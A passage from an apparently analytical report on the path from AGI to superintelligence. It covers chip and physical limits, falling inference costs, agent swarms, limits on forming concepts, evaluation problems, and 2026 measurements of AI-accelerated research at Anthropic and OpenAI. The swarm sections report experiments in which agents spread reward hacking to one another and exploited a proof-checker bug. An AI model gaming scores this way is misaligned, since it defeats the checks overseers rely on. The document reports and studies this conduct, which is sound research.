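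The same delays limit training, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied. A model learns from one batch of text at a time, and the chips must adjust the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Each batch requires 400 operations in sequence, counting both the forward and backward passes through the model, and these take at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months of training can therefore include at most about 2.2 billion batches. At four million tokens a batch, that is $9 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, and the largest model that makes good use of so much text would need about $2 \times 10^{31}$ arithmetic operations to train. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at around $10^{31}$ operations and expect chips to start sitting idle much earlier, at around $10^{28}$ with ordinary connections.

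According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and the leading runs grow about fivefold a year. If runs keep growing at that rate from Grok 4's level, chips would begin to idle after about two years and training would reach the barrier after about six. Training would then use 20,000 times as much computation as Grok 4 did, not counting gains from better algorithms. Developers could also raise the barrier by training for longer. It rises with the square of the training time, so training for a year instead of three months would raise it sixteenfold. It might rise a thousandfold if batches can grow faster than the paper assumes.

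### Dettmers's case that the limits have arrived

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let AI models run on less memory, thinks the limits are much closer. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) argues that discussions of superintelligence treat computation as abstract when it is a physical process. To be useful, a chip has to bring distant information together, and the resources needed to move data rise quickly with distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with memory, so memory now covers almost the whole area of a chip.

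Dettmers claimed that GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he argued, designers have added one-time features such as faster memory and lower precision, and these have nearly run out. He expected improvements in how chips work together in racks to end in 2026 or 2027. He also argued that each further step in AI's ability needs exponentially more computation. Better GPUs used to offset this, but without them the cost grows exponentially too, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". On this view, a superintelligence couldn't overcome these limits by redesigning itself, because the standard design of language models is already close to the physical optimum.

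(Dettmers's AGI would also have to do physical work, a higher bar than the one used here, so some of the essay's pessimism is about robots. A month later, Dettmers wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.)

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' capacity, and that running models often uses less than 10%. Existing models had also been trained on old hardware, so the effect of the newest chips had yet to show. If Fu is right, perfect software could make training five times as efficient and running models more than ten times as efficient. These gains would be large, but they too could be made only once, and some of the idle capacity is due to the delays in moving data that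 Dettmers describes. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu said that agents could already help to write this difficult low-level code. AI might therefore recover some of the wasted capacity itself.

The claim about 2018 is contradicted by Epoch AI's figures, which show performance per dollar still doubling every 2.5 years through Nvidia's latest generation. Part of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI counts the one-off features, though it agrees with Dettmers that the gains from lower precision are mostly gone. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents is harder to reconcile with Dettmers's argument. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the same year, and the difference reflects better memory and faster links between chips, the weak points that Dettmers identified. But Dettmers expected such improvements to last until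 2026 or 2027, so another year or two of data would be a fairer test.

Even if Dettmers is right about hardware and chips never improve again, better algorithms alone would let a flat budget run 243 times as many copies after five years. Algorithms would also have to stall to stop the direct route, and Dettmers's evidence that they will is much weaker. It is mainly a judgement that today's designs are near the optimum, plus a general argument that ideas in one field are too closely related to keep yielding large gains. The comparison with biology doesn't help much either. Dettmers argues that human brains can't grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a larger one, but a data centre can draw a gigawatt, 50 million times the power of a brain.

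### Limits too remote to decide the matter

Physics does set firm limits on computers. The best known is Landauer's: erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$kT \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 500 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second uses $2 \times 10^{-12}$ joules for each. If a step has to erase about a thousand bits, the chip uses some 700,000 times the minimum.

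At the recent pace of about a third a year, chips would take half a century to become 700,000 times as efficient and reach Landauer's limit. Real chips will stop well short of that because they need a margin against errors and have to send signals along wires. Even if the practical limit is a hundred times worse than Landauer's, chips would take more than thirty years to reach it. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps in reverse might get around it. Whether AGI leads to superintelligence within a few years depends on shortages and costs that appear long before chips reach these limits.

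Present delays in signals between neighbouring chips also come mainly from engineering, since light travels 2.7 kilometres in nine microseconds, much further than most of these signals have to go. The speed of light would start to matter for models that run about a thousand times faster, because a signal could then cross only a few metres in the time available.

The limit on software improvement may also be far off. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 Forethought paper allowed for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement, which would take between 13 and 34 years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Automated research could reach the limit much sooner, but people disagree about how fast it would be. A distant limit shows that superintelligence is physically possible, but gives very little indication of how quickly software can improve.

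### Whether cheaper AI can replace more chips

If chips stay scarce, the direct route would most plausibly succeed by running each copy on fewer of them. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues describe this figure as an average across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. At that rate, the price would fall about 370,000-fold in five years.

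Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that prices for a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The decline was about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and counting only models that anyone can download and run, where competition between suppliers should already have squeezed out most of the profit. The difference between threefold and thirteenfold matters a great deal here, because sellers can cut their margins only so far, and doing so doesn't free any chips.

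A benchmark score may also overstate the cheaper model's ability. Developers can train a small model to do well on the kinds of question in a test, and it may still be worse than the older, larger model at everything else. That would be a serious loss for an AGI, whose value lies in being general. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that the savings might slow for a related reason, since models below some size probably can't have certain abilities.

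The cost of a fixed level of ability is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running leading models has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as models get larger and spend longer on each problem. The first AGI is therefore likely to be expensive. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. An owner who wants more copies of the same AGI can wait for the price to fall, but one who wants a more capable system has to pay the higher price and so far has no substitute for more chips.

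## 2026: whether current systems turn these advantages into superhuman ability

The supply of chips determines how many copies of an AGI people could run, but not what the copies could do. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence) is the most complete recent attempt to work that out. It appeared in June 2026, and Genewein and colleagues have since revised it to include results from the autumn.

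They don't count today's systems as AGI because the systems, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough. The results from 2026 can therefore show whether the digital advantages already produce superhuman work where AI is strongest, and what hinders it elsewhere, but not what follows AGI.

Genewein and colleagues list much the same digital advantages as Sotala and Bostrom. They stress that all these advantages grow with computing power, so they expect the gap between AI and humans to widen. More computing power also gives people better tools, but it doesn't improve their brains.

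Copies of a model can share what they learn in training as well as their memories. Each copy can train separately, and the developer can average the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers and apply them to every copy. This has limits, because a record of what someone else did may leave out the reasons for it. For example, a model that studies a doctor's past decisions can't see everything the doctor noticed about the patients, so it may learn the wrong rule.

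### Four pathways and seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once:

- **Scaling.** Developers keep adding computation and data and making models larger. Only this pathway has a long enough record to extrapolate.
- **New kinds of algorithm.** Researchers replace today's methods with something very different. Nobody can forecast when.
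- **Groups.** Many AGIs work together and achieve more than any member could. This is the direct route.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** AIs help to build better AIs. This is the research route.

Under a broad definition, recursive self-improvement includes AIs writing better code, designing better chips and producing better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing itself. A group of AIs can also improve by specialising, if specialists need less computation and the computation saved is used to run more of them. So far, groups of AI agents seem to gain mostly from working in parallel and not much from specialising.

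Seven bottlenecks could slow these pathways or block them:

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models need more good text than people write | Simulators, practice and AI-written data |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks | Today's basic method can't reach AGI | Research into other methods |
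| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models that learn from human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests that AIs write and mark |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or a public backlash lead governments to limit AI | Competition between companies and countries |

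Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor problem. The chip industry has taken decades, since the 1970s, to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. On a flat budget, effective compute would grow fourfold a year, and the same increase would take about 25 months. These estimates include only the compute needed to run the AI researchers, who would also need chips for their experiments.

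The argument about groups is the most relevant to the direct route. If research on individual models stalled at human level but effective compute kept growing, people could run millions of AGIs within a few years and organise them into companies, markets or research institutes. Human organisations lose a lot of information because a chief executive can't talk to a hundred thousand employees and relies on summaries from layers of managers. An AGI chief executive could, more or less literally, talk to everyone in the organisation.

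Genewein and colleagues conclude that large enough groups of human-level AGIs would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense". AI would stop exactly at human level only if several bottlenecks were impossible to overcome. They think AI is more likely either to stall before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence, but they have low confidence in this.

A group that does a century of ordinary engineering in a year is quantitatively superhuman, even if it never has an idea that a good engineer couldn't have had. Whether it could do more depends largely on the abstraction barrier, the evaluation problem, and how well agents work together.

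### Whether AI can go beyond human concepts

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, hypothesizes that computation alone can't extract new concepts from the world, a limit called the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force, probability and cause. People extracted those concepts by observing the world and experimenting on it for thousands of years. If Lerchner is right, a model may recombine human concepts with superhuman speed and memory but never form a new one.

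Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, also worries that one of a digital mind's advantages, its fast connection, might make it worse at forming concepts. People take in and give out information slowly, which forces them to compress what they know into deep, general ideas. A digital mind with a fast connection has less need to do this.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But no human scientist of the time could have done so either, because the necessary mathematics and measurements took another two centuries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer test, in which an AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025, he thought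 it clear that no AI could pass it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to a leading journal. OpenAI published ten more results in August. In September, its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that a smooth fluid flow under an outside force can break down in finite time. Hundreds more results followed in October.

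Some sceptical judgements from that summer are already out of date. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* held that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Its examples of AI's abilities and limitations included an attempt by Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 150 years, and a proof found with AI appeared in November.

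Results in theoretical physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. For less than $150, it did up to about ten working weeks of expert calculation. This is a superhuman combination of speed, cost and reliability, but experts had chosen the problems and made them well defined.

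The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out this gap in August in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. He argues that proving statements is only one part of mathematics, and that asking good questions and opening new fields matter more.

Choosing good questions matters because there are so many bad ones. The number of mathematical statements that could fit on one line of a journal page is larger than the number of particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them in order, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach Erdős's problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions with almost no searching of this kind.

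Ord also tried to measure how much of the work lies in the question, noting that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem that settles it except the one bit that gives the answer. This shows that questions contain a lot of information, but it is a poor measure of effort, because the one-bit answer to Erdős's question took mathematicians and machines eighty years to find.

Ord's point about new fields is stronger. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved space, higher dimensions and fractals to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Being better at proving theorems about triangles would probably not have helped anyone find them sooner.

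(Ord doesn't claim that AI can't do these things. He thought there was very little evidence either way, and that AI might learn them quickly.)

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) accepted that AI had progressed most where answers are easy to check, such as in finding counterexamples. But he argued that if AI can't ask powerful questions, as Ord suggested, then it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He concluded that the ability matters less than people think, at least for work such as AI research, where a method's measured results matter more than the theory behind it.

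Both of them may draw the line between questions and proofs too sharply. A long proof depends on many intermediate questions, such as whether a simpler version of the problem is true, or which quantity to keep track of. Nobody hands these to the prover. An AI that solves a famous problem with little help must have asked some good small questions along the way, although small questions within a known field are a long way from inventing probability theory. (VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its agents had benefited from a researcher's private data, so the Navier–Stokes result may also owe something to human ideas.)

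The abstraction barrier therefore still stands in 2026, but it looks less restrictive than it did. Nearly all the best-known results used existing human concepts to answer questions that people had posed. They also showed how much was left to find with those concepts, so a system that never formed a new one could still do a great deal that human experts had failed to do for decades. It would fall short of superintelligence in the full sense, which covers virtually all domains and so presumably includes inventing new theories.

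### What more agents add

OpenAI used a swarm of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Davenport's *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). The agents worked for 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, according to *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of an essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. People set the overall goals and changed the direction once.

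At those figures, the swarm did 880,000 agent-hours of work, the equivalent of one agent running continuously for a century. Each agent sent about 270 messages, or three an hour. Several studies show why 10,000 agents are not 10,000 times as good as one.

One reason is that some steps have to wait for others. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulated tasks as networks of steps, in which an agent can start a step only after the swarm has finished the steps it builds on. If a task contains $W$ hours of work in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes $D$ hours, then $N$ agents need at least

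$$\max\left(\frac{W}{N},\, D\right)$$

hours. Take a task with 1,000 hours of work and a longest chain of 50 hours. Ten agents need at least 100 hours and twenty need at least 50. After that, extra agents can't shorten the job at all, and the only way to finish sooner is to use faster agents or find a plan with a shorter chain.

Coordination also takes extra tokens. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, Ord's September essay *Swarm Scaling* found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

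More generally, using ten times as many agents helped as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This relationship is the exponent $\lambda$ in the growth models, with a value between about 0.5 and 0.7. The table extends the pattern to larger swarms.

| Agents | Equivalent speed-up for one agent | Token cost compared with one agent doing the job alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3.3 times |
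| 100 | 9 to 25 times | 4 to 11 times |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 times | 8 to 37 times |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 times | 16 to 123 times |

The lower rows are extrapolations, and performance could fall faster in very large swarms. If the extrapolations are roughly right, a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years to match what the 10,000 agents did in 88 hours, provided it could keep making progress for that long.

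These numbers are fairly favorable to the direct route, because so far AIs seem to lose about as much by working together as people do. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

But finishing sooner is different from solving harder problems, as the futurist Ramez Naam stressed in October. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he agreed that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argued that the gains on harder problems often shrink extremely quickly and may stop altogether. He concluded that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

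Naam and Ord can both be right. Ord compares a swarm with a single agent that has more tokens, but extra tokens have diminishing returns for a single agent too. Suppose that every tenfold increase in tokens lets an agent solve another 5% of a set of problems. A thousand agents would do as well as one agent with 27 to 125 times as many tokens, so they would solve only another 7% to 10% of the set. If the single agent's performance stops rising beyond some amount of thinking, the swarm's might stop at about the same level.

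The Navier–Stokes result counts against the more pessimistic reading, since that problem was among the hardest in mathematics. But it is one success, and it doesn't show how much was due to the swarm and how much to a better underlying model. That difference is crucial for the direct route, in which the model stays the same. Running the same model on the same problem with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would help to measure the swarm's contribution.

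Adding agents sometimes makes performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from late 2025, compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, all with matching budgets. Its four benchmarks included financial analysis and web research. Several agents did better than one on tasks that divided cleanly into parts, but they could do much worse on tasks with a lot of tool use and many steps that depended on earlier ones.

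The fixed budget explains part of this, because the tokens an agent uses to explain its work to another agent are not available for the work itself. Agents also duplicate effort, and as Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* points out, a single error can spread through all the later steps. These effects leave much unexplained, since the study's formula for predicting performance accounted for only about half of the variation.

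Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations for AI agents as carefully as they design companies. In October, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had been wrong, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained one agent to create and direct others, without training the others, and had cut the waiting time for an answer by a factor of 4.5.

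Swarms may also need only a few very capable members. The coding company Cursor divides its swarms into planners, which run on the best models, and workers, which run on cheaper ones. *Cursor Agent Swarms* explains that only a few parts of a large task, such as the main design decisions, need the strongest model. That would help a swarm in which most AGIs are at the level of a typical human but some are excellent planners.

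One of Cursor's swarms built a web browser from scratch, but Lin, a member of the team, concedes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software". A browser has thousands of parts that have to work together, and adding agents helps much more with producing those parts than with making them consistent.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

A group can be more reliable than its members if the members make different mistakes. Suppose five experts each get 10% of questions wrong, independently of one another. A majority vote is then wrong less than 1% of the time. If the experts are instead copies that always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, however many copies vote.

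Real copies fall between these cases. Their answers can differ because they receive different instructions or information, or because their word choice is partly random. But they had the same training, so a misconception in one is likely to be in all of them. If an agent has a 10% error rate and half of its errors come from such misconceptions, voting can remove the other half, but adding more copies won't bring the rate below 5%. Mixing different models should help, but less so if their developers trained them on much the same text.

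Communication can make the problem worse, because agents copy one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a fault in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

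When AI copies share what they learn, a bad habit can spread from one copy to all the others within minutes, just as a discovery can. A human organisation learns more slowly, but its mistakes also take longer to spread, which gives someone a chance to notice them.

A group of similar agents can disagree about what to do. In the 2026 experiment in which agents exploited a bug in an automated proof checker, some of the other agents pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, according to Genewein and colleagues. They had no means of punishing anyone or getting the experimenters to step in, and the researchers who ran the experiment thought that giving them such a means could have contained the cheating. A group's rules may therefore matter as much as the number of members.

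### Where AI can tell that it has improved

The cheating experiments illustrate a more general problem with evaluation. To improve at a task through practice, a system needs something that scores its attempts. In a February 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread, *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, Ord observed that training by trial and reward improves only some abilities, such as those whose results a computer can verify.

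Mathematics is the clearest case. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can do this without understanding the ideas or comparing them with a human example, so it can approve a proof that no human would have found and is as useful above human level as below it. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, thinks this explains much of the commercial interest in the subject. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he says that people are coming to see combining machine learning's insights with "the precision you get from mathematics" as the key to general intelligence.

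Code comes close to being fully checkable by machine, because a computer can run a program, compare its output with the right answer, and measure its speed and memory use exactly. Another large project for Cursor's swarm was rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation, and a huge collection of tests already existed for it. *Cursor Agent Swarms* notes that most real work has nothing comparable. Even good tests check only the cases that somebody thought of, and they don't measure whether a program is pleasant to use or easy to maintain.

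Neither kind of checker can test whether a question was worth asking, so a proof of a dull theorem passes as easily as a proof of a deep one. This is one reason to expect the gap Ord described to last longer than the gap in proving did. He could find no good benchmark for asking questions, and therefore no obvious way to train a model to do it.

Most other fields rely on human judgement or on answers that humans have worked out. Chandra and colleagues found that several of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong because they differed from the official ones, but the errors were in the human solutions. Training on the original answers would have taught the model to repeat the experts' mistakes. The same could happen in any subject where AI becomes better than the people who mark its work, and it would be harder to notice where nobody can redo the calculation.

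Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways around this. AIs could create the tests, for instance by setting problems for one another or competing in games where a stronger opponent always makes the test harder. Or developers could give AI open-ended goals that require general intelligence, such as making scientific progress. Success at these is meaningful but rare, and may take years to confirm. Their own standard for superintelligence would also be slow to test, since the human side of the comparison would take a decade.

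Experiments on the physical world are slow as well. Clark reports on SciUniverse, 92 tasks that test whether AI can run a largely automated laboratory, for example by preparing samples and interpreting real measurements. The best model in the comparison, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3% of the tasks at about $41 each. Clark also quotes DeepMind researchers who expect that physical resources and testing will hold back AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas will.

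Results on freelance work show that current systems are uneven and that this can change quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which got 98% of the physics calculations right, scored about 21%.

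Freelance projects have no proof checker, yet success rates on them rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. This is some evidence that the evaluation problem isn't a barrier below human level. It doesn't show whether the problem is a barrier above human level, because success only means that the work is at least as good as a professional's, and the success rate can't exceed 100%. Once scores get that high, judges might also struggle to tell excellent work from work that only looks excellent.

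Forecasting doesn't need human judges, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. As a team, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points a year before the spring round, but by that round the gap was already about as small as in the summer. The bots caught up within a year, then didn't clearly pull ahead between spring and summer.

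Two rounds are too few to tell whether this is a temporary pause or a lasting limit. Progress may well be slower from here, because a forecaster that practises on future events has to wait months for each result, and some events are close to unpredictable.

The lack of a reliable signal also limits the benefit of copying. If an agent succeeds on 41.3% of freelance projects and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts at a project would succeed about 80% of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker can search a thousand attempts for one that works. On a freelance project, somebody has to recognise the good attempt, and a copy of the agent acting as judge may prefer the same flawed version that the others produced.

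## 2026: measured acceleration of AI research and the dispute over what it implies

Results in AI research are harder to check than mathematical proofs but easier to check than most freelance work. Researchers can train a small model with a new method and measure whether it does better, but they can't confirm in seconds, as they could with a proof checker, that the method will still help in a model a thousand times larger. The research route to superintelligence depends on how good AI is at this work. Modellers had been guessing this from the history of chess programs and computer vision. In the second half of 2026, two leading companies published measurements of their own research, and one let outsiders examine its internal records.

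### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The outsiders came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. METR's findings are in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

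Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

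The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
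| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The second row matters more than the interval in the first. A confidence interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis, and here the choice of method alone can change the estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR suggested that the figure may be lower with all developers included either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

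The estimate also depends on internal models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newest of these raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

These figures all concern well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how closely they track broader ability. Anthropic's models were also nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, which leaves fewer hard questions for measuring further progress.

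METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

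The public cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since knowing what is and isn't slowing down a leading laboratory would be very useful to its rivals. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would probably not have settled the matter.

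Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. This agreement makes it somewhat less likely that METR misread the data, but both estimates are based on Anthropic's records.

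Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

### Another explanation for the doubling

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out after METR's report appeared that scores had sped up once before. The best scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Almost all of the acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when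 their pace also roughly doubled.

The two companies each sped up once, by a similar factor, about a year apart. Nobody credited the first acceleration to AI coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. nostalgebraist asked why the second could not have come from Anthropic making the same improvement in training later.

This explanation fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included all developers. It is also consistent with METR's finding about training computation, because a company can gain a lot by moving computation from one kind of training to another without buying chips any faster. METR's 80% is evidence against it, but METR's reasons are mostly redacted. Readers who trust METR should think that AI is the main cause, though the published scores alone are not enough to tell.

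Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If a change in training methods caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level or fall back as the gains run out. If help from AI caused it, the pace could keep rising as the models improve.

### What the companies measured

Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile tried to measure AI's contribution directly. In a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

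Extrapolations of this rapid growth can vary widely because almost any curve fits two points. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which is often how a new technology spreads, passes 90% by about the start of February 2027. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who expected Claude to lead internal research by mid-2027 and thought research would plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year.

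The share is also hard to interpret. It is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude presumably took over the easiest work first, so the last tenth might be much harder to automate than the first.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% does not mean that agents could do 46% of all such work. If researchers have started to delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the doubling since March understates the improvement.

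The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are lower, but the agents still use chips that could have run experiments, and a shortage of chips might hold research back.

Code output is the least informative of these measures. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. By the third quarter, according to its October securities filing, the figure was over 45 times the 2024 level. That is a more than fivefold rise in one quarter, and METR's estimate gives no indication that Anthropic's research productivity rose by as much.

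### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate how much more with a three-step inference. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Effective compute grows through better methods and through more training computation, which researchers' work hardly affects. Suppose each used to supply half a unit of progress a year. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies half a unit, so methods have to supply one and a half units to double the total. That means they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

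**Research requires computation for experiments as well as labour.** If labour ($L$) and computation ($C$) count equally, as in the growth models' formula $R = L^{0.5}C^{0.5}$, research effort ($R$) rises only with the square root of labour when computation is fixed. Making research two to three times as effective with the same computation would therefore take four to nine times as much labour.

**Ideas get harder to find.** A company that makes progress faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra concludes that after several months at this pace, effective labour might need to have risen about tenfold by now, but she stresses that the true figure could be much lower or higher.

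As a rough illustration of the third step, suppose that improved methods normally triple AI's efficiency each year, that methods are now improving 2.5 times as fast, and that $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. The faster pace requires about 6 times the labour at the start ($2.5^2$), about 11 times after four months, and about 32 times after a year. Cotra's figure of ten therefore assumes that AI has been speeding up research for only part of the year, which agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more at the beginning.

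Two of the assumptions make a large difference, as the next table shows. Its figures leave out the third step and are based on the assumption that methods previously supplied half of all progress.

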